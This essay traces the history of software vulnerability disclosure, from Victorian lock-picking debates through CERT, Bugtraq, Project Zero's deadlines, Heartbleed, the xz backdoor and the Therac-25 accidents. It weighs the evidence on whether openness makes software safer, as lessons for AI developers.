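# Secrecy and disclosure in safety-critical software: what AI developers can learn from open source

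## How did software developers come to publish their security flaws?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security flaw in software, whether they are its developers, the companies that depend on it or the public. Developers and independent researchers have argued about it since the 1980s, and most now follow a compromise in which the finder tells the developer privately, the developer gets a limited time to repair the flaw, and then the details become public. Volunteers and companies working on open source software, whose code anyone may read, worked out many of the detailed rules. The stakes are highest in safety-critical software, such as that in aircraft or medical devices, because its failure can injure or kill people. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar choices about disclosing the failures they find in their models.

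### One bug, from discovery to repair

Smallpic, an invented example, is a program that shrinks the photographs people upload to websites. It is open source, which means anyone may read its source code, change it and pass it on. Thousands of websites run it. One unpaid person, the maintainer, reviews the changes others propose and releases new versions, working mostly in the evenings.

Every photograph file begins with its width and height. Smallpic reads those two numbers, reserves enough memory for a picture of that size and copies the picture in, without checking that the numbers are correct. A researcher reading the code notices that a file could list a width of ten pixels but contain a million. Smallpic would then write past the end of the reserved memory, over whatever lay next to it. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to do something they should not be able to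 do. The researcher then builds an exploit, a file whose surplus data lands in exactly the right place to make the website's computer run commands of the researcher's choosing.

The repair, or patch, is three lines of code that compare the declared size with the real one and reject the file if they differ. It protects nobody until the websites install it. Because the code is open, anybody can compare the new version with the old one and work out the flaw from the three new lines. So the researcher and the maintainer agree to an embargo, a period of silence that lasts until a set day, when the patch and a public warning will appear together.

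The researcher could instead have published everything on the first day, including the exploit, but that would have alerted the websites and the attackers at the same time. Another option was to say nothing and leave the flaw for somebody else to find. People argued over these same choices long before software existed.

### Locks and ciphers

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and picked two of the most trusted locks in England, Chubb's detector lock and a Bramah lock that had long stood in its maker's window with a public challenge attached. Many people thought it wrong to discuss openly how locks could be picked, because this would teach thieves. Hobbs and Dodd called this a fallacy in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). They wrote that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and had known a good deal about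 picking locks long before locksmiths discussed it among themselves.

The safe maker George Price complained in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* (1856) that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", or at least every one with the right tools and enough dexterity. Yet Price also reported that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, and thought it fortunate that so few people had noticed. This weakens both sides' arguments. If thieves were as well informed as Hobbs and Dodd supposed, they should already have been using the published method. But Bramah had not replaced the lock in its window in those years either. Price records that after Hobbs picked the lock in public, the firm fitted it with its current improvements and put it back with its challenge.

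Hobbs sold locks himself, so he had a commercial reason to embarrass Chubb and Bramah. (In 1854 one of Chubb's locksmiths in turn opened Hobbs's supposedly unpickable Protector lock.) People who publish flaws in other people's software have been suspected of the same motive.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, turned a related idea into a rule. He listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Only the key, a short, changeable piece of information that sets up the cipher for its users, has to stay secret. An army issues the same cipher to hundreds of officers, so the enemy will eventually capture a copy, and changing a key is far easier than replacing the whole system and retraining everyone who uses it. Civilian cryptographers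 adopted the rule in the twentieth century, though governments tried for a time to control what they published.

Programmers often cite Kerckhoffs's principle in favour of open source. It does support open code, because a program that is safe only while nobody reads it will stop being safe when somebody does. It is a weaker argument for publishing a known vulnerability. Kerckhoffs set a goal for designers, and a vulnerability is a place where they have failed to meet it. Until it is fixed, users' safety does depend on attackers not knowing about it.

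### CERT, Bugtraq and "information anarchy"

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a good part of the early Internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University to collect and pass on reports of vulnerabilities. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) explained in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that people sent CERT the flaws they had found, and CERT verified them, alerted the vendor (the company or project that supplies the software) and published the details once the vendor had a fix.

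This let vendors decide when a flaw would be published, and a vendor could prevent publication by never producing a fix. Schneier wrote that many flaws went unfixed for years, and that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak publicly or ran smear campaigns against those who did. Schneier was a partisan in this dispute, but Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's products and those of others, described a similar experience. Its researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

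Researchers who had lost patience began posting vulnerabilities, sometimes with working exploits, to Bugtraq, a public mailing list started in 1993. Publishing the details to everyone as early as possible became known as full disclosure. In July 2002 Len Rose started a second, lightly moderated list called Full Disclosure for people who felt that Bugtraq had changed for the worse.

The best-known criticism of full disclosure came in 2001 from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, the office that received reports of flaws in Windows. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, pointed to five worms that had struck within a year: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each exploited a vulnerability for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and each used the published techniques, in some cases with identical code and file names. Culp disputed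 the benefits that defenders of full disclosure claimed. He argued that administrators did not need the details to protect their networks, because they could install a patch without knowing how the flaw worked. He also argued that publication had not frightened users into acting, since vendors had released the relevant patches as much as a year before the worms and few people had installed them. Defenders also claimed that disclosure put pressure on vendors, but Culp warned that if open discussion always ended in attacks, vendors would find unspecified "other ways to protect their customers".

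Culp compared full disclosure to shouting "fire" in a crowded movie house. Elias Levy (2001), who moderated Bugtraq, replied that Culp had "entirely missed the fact that the movie house is on fire."

Schneier gave a more systematic answer the following month. He asked readers to picture a graph of danger against time for a single vulnerability. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw. It rises when someone finds it and again as word spreads, then jumps when someone writes an exploit, because people with no skill can then attack. It falls once there is a patch, but never to zero, because many users don't install patches. Schneier called the area under this curve the window of exposure. The aim is to make it as small as possible, either by keeping the flaw secret to limit the danger or by publishing it to force a quicker fix and shorten the period of danger.

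He thought the experience of the previous eight years or so favoured publication. Vendors that had once belittled reports of flaws now hurried to release fixes. He also thought detail mattered, because a vendor can dismiss a vague report as false and a precise one without demonstration code as theoretical, and because outsiders need the code to check that a patch works.

Culp and Schneier agreed on more than their tone suggests. Culp accepted that, once a patch was out, researchers could publish which products a flaw affected, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. Schneier wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice before publishing, and agreed that handing out easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when exploiting them would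 do serious harm. They still disagreed about who should set the publication date and how much technical detail to release.

Culp's evidence also came from after a patch was released, and Schneier's from before. The worms Culp cited attacked flaws that already had patches, so keeping the flaws secret until then would not have stopped them. They are a reason to be careful with exploit code even after the patch is out. The neglected flaws Schneier described had no patch yet, which is a reason to set a deadline, and one rule could account for both concerns.

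### Coordinated disclosure and its deadline

The rule that most of the industry settled on first went by the name of responsible disclosure, which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Microsoft later pressed for the more neutral term, coordinated disclosure. For Smallpic it would go like this:

1. The researcher writes privately to the address that the project keeps for security reports, describes the flaw, attaches the exploit file as proof, and says on what day the details will come out.
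2. The maintainer acknowledges the report within a few days, reproduces the fault and judges how serious it is.
3. The maintainer writes a patch and the researcher tests it, since a first attempt may miss a variant of the flaw or introduce a new one.
4. If other organisations ship Smallpic inside their own products, the maintainer warns them shortly before the release so that they can have updates ready.
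5. On the agreed day the maintainer releases the new version with an advisory, a public notice of which versions are vulnerable, what an attacker could do and what to install. It usually carries a CVE number, from a shared catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name.
6. The advisory credits the researcher, who often gets no other payment.

If the vendor has not released a patch by the deadline, the researcher publishes the flaw anyway. Without that threat, the vendor would decide when the flaw is published, as under CERT's old procedure.

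Google's Project Zero has the best-known deadline. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the report to make a patch available. If it does, the team waits 30 days after the patch for users to install it and then publishes the details, so a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If it does not, the team publishes on day 90. The team may grant a 14-day grace period to a vendor that can promise a patch within that time, in which case it publishes the details on day 120. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

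The team has rarely made exceptions to these rules. It lists 10 extensions in 2,103 cases. These include Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processor design that stayed secret for 216 days. A vendor that declines to fix a reported flaw gets no embargo, because the team then treats the report as an ordinary bug and makes it public.

According to Google Project Zero's own count in July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 vulnerabilities within its 90-day deadline or the 14-day grace period that can follow it. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities reported since the team introduced the grace period in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629, or about 85%, within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. We can't tell from these figures what the same vendors would have done without a deadline. The closest evidence is the team's report that one unnamed vendor came to respond 40% faster over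 seven years, while another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Both examples come from the team that set the deadline. Still, given the six-month waits the same researchers had experienced over an earlier decade, it is hard to believe that the deadline had no effect.

In July 2025 the team began announcing each report within about a week of sending it, stating who received it, which product it concerns, and when the 90 days run out. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, attributed the change to what he called the upstream patch gap. A chip company may fix its chip's driver software and pass the fix on, but phone makers can take months to build it into an update, and phone owners are no safer until they do. The team announces reports early so that phone makers know to start asking for the fix. Willis denied that this helps attackers, since the team withholds all technical details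 until the deadline.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google gains as a company when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page gave some support to this concern, since 33 of the 44 reports still within their 90 days were about Apple's software. But five of the six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix were about Google's own products, which gives some support to the team.

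The same page suggests that the gap Willis described is hard even to measure. It has a column for the first date on which a user's device is known to have received each fix. The maintainers of FreeType, an open source library that draws text on screens, fixed four reported flaws in 2026, each within four days. The entry in that column is "Unknown" for all four, and for roughly four in five of the year's closed reports overall.

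### Open code, open bug reports and open security details

People who call a software project open may mean any of three things. With open code, anyone can read the source. With open bug reports, anyone can read the project's list of known defects and the discussion of each. With open security details, anyone can read how a vulnerability works, even before there is a patch. A project can be open in one of these ways and not another. Project Zero publishes how flaws in Apple's closed software work, and a company can keep a public list of defects in a program whose code it never shows. Most large open source projects have had open code and open bug reports from early on, but for decades they kept security details secret for a time.

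Linux shows why. Few people install the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by itself. They install a distribution such as Debian or Red Hat, which packages the kernel with thousands of other open source programs and issues its own updates. A flaw in one widely used program therefore needs repair in dozens of distributions at once, and if one of them publishes its fix first, the users of all the others are exposed. In early 1997 the distributors set up a private mailing list, vendor-sec, partly to pass on CERT's advance notices. According to Openwall's *vendor-sec* page, those notices soon stopped, and the list began to receive reports of its own. (Openwall is a security project that also produces a Linux distribution.)

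A mailing list of secret flaws is an attractive target, and in 2011 someone broke into vendor-sec. *The future of vendor-sec* (Edge, 2011) reports that the intruder had probably been on the list's server since about 20 January, more than a month before the members found out. The list had between 80 and 100 subscribers, and their messages were sent unencrypted. Hours after the moderator announced the break-in, the intruder came back and wrecked the machine. The list may also have been less useful than its members thought. Red Hat's security team first learned of 69 vulnerabilities there in 2008 but only 29 in 2010. Those 29 made up about 4% of the vulnerabilities the team fixed that year, and only four of them were severe.

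Most of the members still wanted a closed list. When an objector on a public list said that fixing issues secretly was unacceptable, Solar Designer (the pseudonym of Alexander Peslyak, who leads Openwall) replied in *Re: Closed list* (2011) that the objector was confusing two practices. A developer can fix a flaw in secret and never tell anyone, or fix it in secret and publish the fix and an explanation on an agreed date. He thought the community should avoid the first practice and could accept the second.

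The lists that Openwall now runs for the distributions follow that distinction closely. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* page limits any embargo to 14 days and recommends fewer than seven. Whoever reports a flaw must then post it to the public list, oss-security, with enough detail for outsiders to fix it too. Reporters may hold back an exploit that is not essential to the explanation, but Openwall encourages them to release it within a further 1 to 30 days, which addresses part of Culp's complaint. If a fix is already visible in a project's public code, the flaw generally counts as public, for the same reason as with Smallpic's three lines. The distributors who receive a report may use it only to prepare their own fixes and, in rare cases, to protect their most essential servers. A distribution that habitually takes more than ten days to release fixes cannot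 join, since its users would gain little from the early notice.

Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page asks people to report security bugs privately. It says that sensitive fixes may need to be coordinated with the Linux distributions' mailing list, and that the distributions will usually want at least a few days to test them. The kernel's developers worked with this arrangement for many years.

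Openwall (2026) counted 139 embargoed reports to the list from January to October 2026, compared with 79 in all of 2025 (Openwall, 2025). Half of the 2026 reports reached the public list within 6.73 days. The average was 8.62 days, up from 6.95, and a few reports took far longer than the 14-day limit. Some of these flaws were public elsewhere sooner. A flaw in the text editor sed, for example, took 32 days to reach oss-security but came out elsewhere after 11. The longest delay was nearly 58 days, for a report whose sender had asked for a 90-day embargo. It appeared on the public list under the heading "AI slop". Because AI has made bugs easier to find, some projects have since abandoned embargoes altogether. Linux kernel documentation now says that anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance should treat it as public.

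## Does openness make software more secure?

The evidence that vendors fix flaws sooner when somebody publishes them is much better than the evidence that code is safer when anyone can read it. Defenders of openness tend to treat these as one claim, but either could be true without the other.

### "Given enough eyeballs"

The best-known argument for open code is Linus's Law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond stated it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) and named it after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. He argued that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost any problem and someone will see how to fix it. He drew this lesson from running an open source mail program, fetchmail, as a deliberate test of the way Linux's developers worked.

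Raymond's explanation was that debugging is easy to share. People looking for bugs have to talk to the maintainer but rarely to each other, so a project can add hundreds of people without the meetings and misunderstandings that slow down a large programming team. They also bring different tools and habits, and a bug that baffles one person may be obvious to another. Torvalds corrected him on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

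Raymond's main evidence was Linux. He wrote that if the law were false, a system so complex, changed by so many people, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That is a reasonable argument about crashes and malfunctions, because users run into those and complain. But users may never run into a vulnerability. Nobody uploading holiday photographs to a website that runs Smallpic will ever send a file that misstates its own width, so thousands of users could run the program for years without triggering the flaw, and someone would have to look for it to find it.

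A long list of contributors is poor evidence that anyone has reviewed the code. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's Law on the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 by comparing the log of who had changed each file with the list of known vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files that fewer had changed. This doesn't refute Raymond, because the log recorded people changing code and his claim was about people checking it. Files that many developers change may also be larger, more complicated or more often searched for flaws.

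### Anderson's tie

Open code helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, applied a model that engineers use to predict how reliable a program becomes as they test it. He concluded that, under the model's assumptions, openness helps both sides equally.

The model assumes a large program with enough bugs for statistics to apply, and testers who find them at random. Each bug has its own discovery rate, Eᵢ, so the probability that it is still undiscovered after t hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt). Obvious bugs have high rates, so testers find them early, while obscure ones take longer. Adding up the contributions of the remaining bugs, Anderson found that the chance of a security failure in the next hour of testing is roughly K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. If K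 is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing will on average run for another 10,000 hours before it fails. Engineers of safety-critical software had known this rule of thumb for years, and a 1985 study of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems had found the same pattern in practice.

Suppose the owner now hides the source code, and this makes every bug ten times as hard to find. An attacker needs ten hours to do what used to take one. But the people testing the program to repair it are slowed just as much, so their 10,000 hours remove only as many bugs as 1,000 hours would have before. That leaves enough easy bugs for the program to fail once in every 1,000 hours at the old pace, or 10,000 hours at the attacker's new pace, which is the same as before the code was hidden. In symbols, if hiding the code makes bugs λ times harder to find, defenders have done only t/λ hours of effective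 testing, which raises the failure rate to λK/t. The attacker's slower pace divides that by λ, which gives K/t again.

An obvious objection is that a company can hide its code from everyone else and still use it for its own testing. Anderson replied that the company's testers do only a small share of the total testing. A few dozen of them might work on a large product for a year, and then tens of thousands of outsiders try it out without the source. Even if having the source made each employee a hundred times as effective, he thought, the outsiders' testing would soon exceed theirs. This argument holds for a product like Windows, but it is much less convincing for a specialised product with few outside testers, or for a company that can search its own code far more productively than outsiders can probe it. In those cases, secrecy has an advantage even under the model.

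The result upset people, and in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), Anderson wrote that some readers had taken it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. He had meant only that openness in itself favours neither attackers nor defenders, so any real difference between an open and a closed program must come from a departure from the model. Most of the 2002 paper's discussion of security is about such departures.

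Speed is one of them. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the Linux source for places where it would work, while finding out whether it works on Windows takes laborious experiments. Attackers on open code therefore get a head start unless defenders search it first. Defenders are sometimes slow; according to the 1985 study, IBM fixed a mainframe bug only after people had reported it eight times.

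Attackers can also focus their attention more narrowly than defenders can. Anderson compared defenders to a sheriff's men in the Wild West, who have to guard every bank on the frontier while the bandits choose one. Testing is boring, and volunteers mostly fix the failures that irritate them, so they are unlikely to study Linux's smartcard drivers as hard as an enemy government might. Anderson also gave two counterarguments. A big enough community may include somebody who would happily check those drivers for free, and if bugs are scattered at random, an attacker gains nothing by concentrating on one area.

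He gave more weight to the number of obscure bugs. If a system has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours, some bug will turn up about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs roughly that long to find a way in. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand of the million bugs, and has about one chance in a thousand of having found the one the attacker will use. Defenders of open and closed software both face this disadvantage, which suggests that writing fewer bugs matters more than who may read the code.

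The remaining departures concern motives. Anderson raised the possibility that programmers write tidier code if they know strangers will read it. The economist Hal Varian had shown that when security depends on everybody's combined effort, each person tends to do less than would be best for the group and to rely on the others. In the experience of Anderson's team, vendors of security products often kept quiet about bugs until publicity, such as television coverage, forced them to act. Some of these effects favour open code and others favour closed code. Nobody can work out the balance from theory alone, because it depends on how much scrutiny a given program gets.

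### Do the flaws ever run out?

All of this assumes that finding and fixing flaws makes a program noticeably safer. Rescorla doubted this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). He could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at the same rate for years. If that many vulnerabilities remain, fixing one does little to stop an attacker from finding another, and the reviewers' effort is largely wasted.

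In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter of MIT Lincoln Laboratory checked this on OpenBSD, an open source operating system. The answer ought to be favourable there, because OpenBSD's developers have long put security first. The researchers took the version released in May 1998 as their baseline and followed the system through fifteen versions and seven and a half years. They collected 140 vulnerabilities from OpenBSD's own security page and four public databases, then examined old versions of the source code by hand to find out when each flaw had entered it.

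Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the baseline version. That is 62%, almost the same as the share of the final version's code that had not changed since the baseline (at least 61%). People reported 58 vulnerabilities in this old code during the first half of the study and 28 during the second. The decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and one fitted the data acceptably. Under that model, reports had slowed from about one every 20 days to one every 42, and about two thirds of the old flaws had been found.

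So the number of old flaws does fall, but slowly. Half of those discovered during the study took more than 2.6 years to find, and that figure is a minimum because other flaws had not yet been found.

Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that their study's main weakness was that nobody had recorded how hard people were looking for flaws, so a fall in reports could also mean that flaw hunters had lost interest in OpenBSD. The study also had no closed system for comparison, and the researchers had picked OpenBSD because its developers were unusually careful. Their results are good evidence that years of skilled attention can reduce the number of flaws in a body of code, but they don't show how much of that attention OpenBSD received because it was open. Openness did make the study possible, since the researchers could date the flaws only because every past change to the code was public.

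*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from the open-source browser Firefox. In both programs, the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time. New code did not get reliably better, so the improvement came mostly from repairing old code. Part of the fall may only reflect that people have had less time to find the flaws in recent versions.

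For most of their first nine years, Firefox had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line of code as OpenBSD. But half of Firefox's flaws were gone within 308 days, compared with 477 for OpenBSD. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenBSD's developers had reviewed the whole code base by hand, while Firefox's developers released a new version every six weeks and paid outsiders for reporting flaws. More people also use Firefox, so more people look for flaws in it. Anyone can read the code of both programs, so openness can't explain the difference in their number of known vulnerabilities per line.

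### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

OpenSSL is an open source library that encrypts the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014 its developers announced a vulnerability that became known as Heartbleed. Two computers with an encrypted connection can check that it is still open by exchanging a short message called a heartbeat. One sends some text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct, which was much the same mistake as Smallpic's. An attacker could send a single character, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and sometimes the website's secret keys.

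A developer had added the faulty lines to the public code at the end of 2011, and they went out to users in March 2012. For two years anyone could have read them, and nobody reported a problem. Much of the Internet's commerce depended on OpenSSL, but the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time.

Heartbleed shows that people don't necessarily read code just because it is public and important, but it isn't evidence that closed code would have been safer. A closed library with one full-time developer would have had even fewer readers, and nobody outside the companies concerned can count the similar mistakes in closed products. The way people found the bug doesn't settle the question either. Neel Mehta, an engineer at Google, found it while auditing OpenSSL's code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently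 with a tool that tests running software from the outside, which would also have worked on a closed program. Mehta and the Codenomicon engineers were being paid to look, and within weeks of the announcement, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies agreed to fund OpenSSL and similar projects through the Linux Foundation.

Heartbleed was an accident, but ten years later somebody deliberately put a flaw into XZ Utils, an open source set of file compression tools that comes with most Linux distributions. For years one maintainer, Lasse Collin, had looked after the project. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. Other accounts, which many investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby project, but gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility.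 By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

Two versions from February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it altered the program that handles remote logins so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine. Jia Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as compression test data. The script that activated it was in the packages that distributors download, but not in the public repository where a reviewer would normally look.

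Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the open source database PostgreSQL, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processor time. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, examined the packages and found the backdoor. He warned Debian and then the distributors' private list, and on 29 March 2024 he posted his analysis on oss-security. Coordinated disclosure would normally require reporting it to the project first, but he did not do so because someone with control of the project appeared to be responsible. The two backdoored versions had reached the test editions of several distributions, but few of the stable editions that most servers run.

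Supporters and critics of open source have both cited this case as evidence. The critics are right that Jia Tan exploited the way open projects normally work, where a stranger can earn trust by doing good work and an exhausted maintainer welcomes the help. But attackers get into closed software too. In 2020 they inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' closed network management software. Thousands of organisations installed the updates, and the code went unnoticed for months until FireEye, a security company, investigated a break-in to its own systems.

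The supporters are right that someone outside the XZ Utils project could fully explain a suspicious delay without asking anyone's permission. But Freund found the backdoor because of the delay, which a closed program could also have shown, so openness helped more with diagnosis than with detection. Freund was also an expert who happened to be measuring performance at the right moment, and we can't infer from one lucky discovery how many other backdoors remain undetected.

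### Does publishing a flaw get it fixed?

This claim is easier to test because patches have dates. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimates how much sooner vendors patch a flaw when the public knows about it. Its data covered flaws from the early 2000s and came from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq. Some flaws were public from the start, others became public later, and some were still unpatched when the data ended. To account for this, the paper uses a type of model that medical researchers use to study survival. The model estimates the chance that a vendor who has not yet released a patch will do so at any given moment, and how much that chance changes once the flaw is public.

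*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open source vendors were quicker than closed source vendors.

These effects are large, but nobody assigned the flaws to be public or secret at random. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the same data as a simple curve showing how long flaws went unpatched, and the result seemed to contradict the belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The two findings may be compatible. If finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first, then private flaws will get quick patches even if secrecy does nothing to speed them up. The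 model is designed to adjust for this, unlike the simple curve. I trust the direction of the model's estimates more than their exact size, which depends on how well the adjustment worked.

A faster patch also doesn't always make users safer. Imagine that a vendor would take 60 days to fix a secret flaw and, going by the estimate above, 31 days to fix a public one. Publication shortens the wait by 29 days, but during the remaining 31 every attacker knows about a flaw that has no patch. Whether users are safer overall depends largely on how many attackers already knew about it.

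Evidence suggests that attackers respond to disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, estimated that flaws that were both public and patched attracted more attacks, on average, than flaws that were still secret. When a patch revealed a previously unpublished flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks. These results fit the worms that Culp complained about. Even a well-run disclosure, with the patch and the warning released on the same day, can bring a burst of attacks on people who are slow to update.

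Vendors rarely face immediate disclosure now. Shi and colleagues found that for most flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox, the patch came out on the same day as the public announcement. Today the prospect of publication is usually what hurries a vendor, as with Project Zero's 90-day deadline. The Arora figures don't measure that directly. Anderson thought that without such a threat "little may get done", but he didn't think it would always work. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing internally about which department was to blame.

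A deadline works on an organisation that has programmers to reassign and a reputation to lose, and many open source projects have neither. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked at 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and 21 for Tomcat, an open source web server. In both projects the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have produced more fixes, or more flaws may have drawn in more people, but either way the additional repairs took additional people. Mozilla can pay for more people, while Smallpic's maintainer has the same few evenings a week whether or not a flaw is public.

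Open code lets outsiders examine a program, and publishing its flaws gives the vendor a reason to repair them. The evidence supports both claims, but not the stronger claim that openness alone makes software secure, because security improved where people had the skill to find and fix flaws and were either paid to do so or cared enough to do it for free.

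## What happened when faults in safety-critical software were hidden or shared?

A vulnerability is dangerous because somebody may attack it. Software can also hurt people by accident, and engineers call protection against such accidents safety, as distinct from security. Suppose a hospital used Smallpic to shrink its X-ray images, and a bug occasionally flipped one from left to right. A surgeon might then operate on the wrong lung. If the maintainer told every hospital that afternoon, they could all check their images, and the disclosure wouldn't help criminals attack anyone.

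The main argument for an embargo is that attackers read announcements too. That argument is much weaker for accidental faults, but manufacturers have other reasons to keep quiet about them, such as lawsuits, lost sales and frightened customers. Safety and security overlap when a stranger can reach the machine and has a motive to misuse it, as with a voting machine or a heart device with a radio.

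### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, a state-owned Canadian company whose main business was nuclear reactors. It treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. AECL installed only eleven of the machines, and they gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records.

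An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that stopped the beam if the settings were wrong. In the Therac-25, AECL left most of that work to software. It apparently assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors, so it left them out of its 1983 safety analysis.

The first overdose burned a woman in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. A normal single dose is about 200 rads, and the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later the company's engineers told him it could not.

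Seven weeks afterwards a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, burned a second woman. AECL could not reproduce the fault, suspected a faulty switch and modified the machines. In a letter, it told four American hospitals to check the position of a part before each treatment, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. AECL then told hospitals that its modification had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. It told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that it could only suspect the cause.

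In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital staff searched for a cause, even X-raying her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, and asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could be responsible. In February 1986 AECL replied with two pages of reasons why it could not be, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". But AECL had sent an engineer to investigate the Hamilton burn seven months earlier, and the woman in Georgia had sued in November, although AECL later wrote that it first heard of her injury in March 1986. The Yakima staff recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later wrote that AECL's claim of a huge improvement in safety had helped persuade them that the machine was not at fault.

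A month later a machine in Tyler, Texas, shut down during a treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The patient had felt something like an electric shock. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said they also told him that AECL knew of no overdoses by any Therac-25. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it burned another man. He died within three weeks, and the first man died that summer.

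Hager took the machine out of use and looked for the fault himself, with help from the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Both times she had entered "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it could miss a correction made during that time. When it did, the screen showed the new setting while part of the machine still used the old one. Hager practised until he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

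On 15 April AECL wrote to every hospital with a Therac-25, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and hold the switch open with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and made the company send another letter.

By then the hospitals had formed a user group, and at its first meeting everyone complained about how little AECL had told them. The company's representative answered that AECL did not want to spread rumours and had no policy of keeping things quiet. Leveson and Turner describe how news of the Tyler accidents also reached users of the older Therac-20 by word of mouth. One of them, Frank Borger of the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started practising on the machine. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same bug as in Tyler.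 The Therac-20's separate circuits had cut off the beam every time, so nobody had been hurt or had thought of the blown fuses as a warning. Borger told the FDA, which told the other Therac-20 hospitals.

The accidents continued after the news was shared. In January 1987 the machine in Yakima overdosed a second patient because of a different bug. A turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path, and the software checked its position only when a counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one, but the company had not yet installed them.

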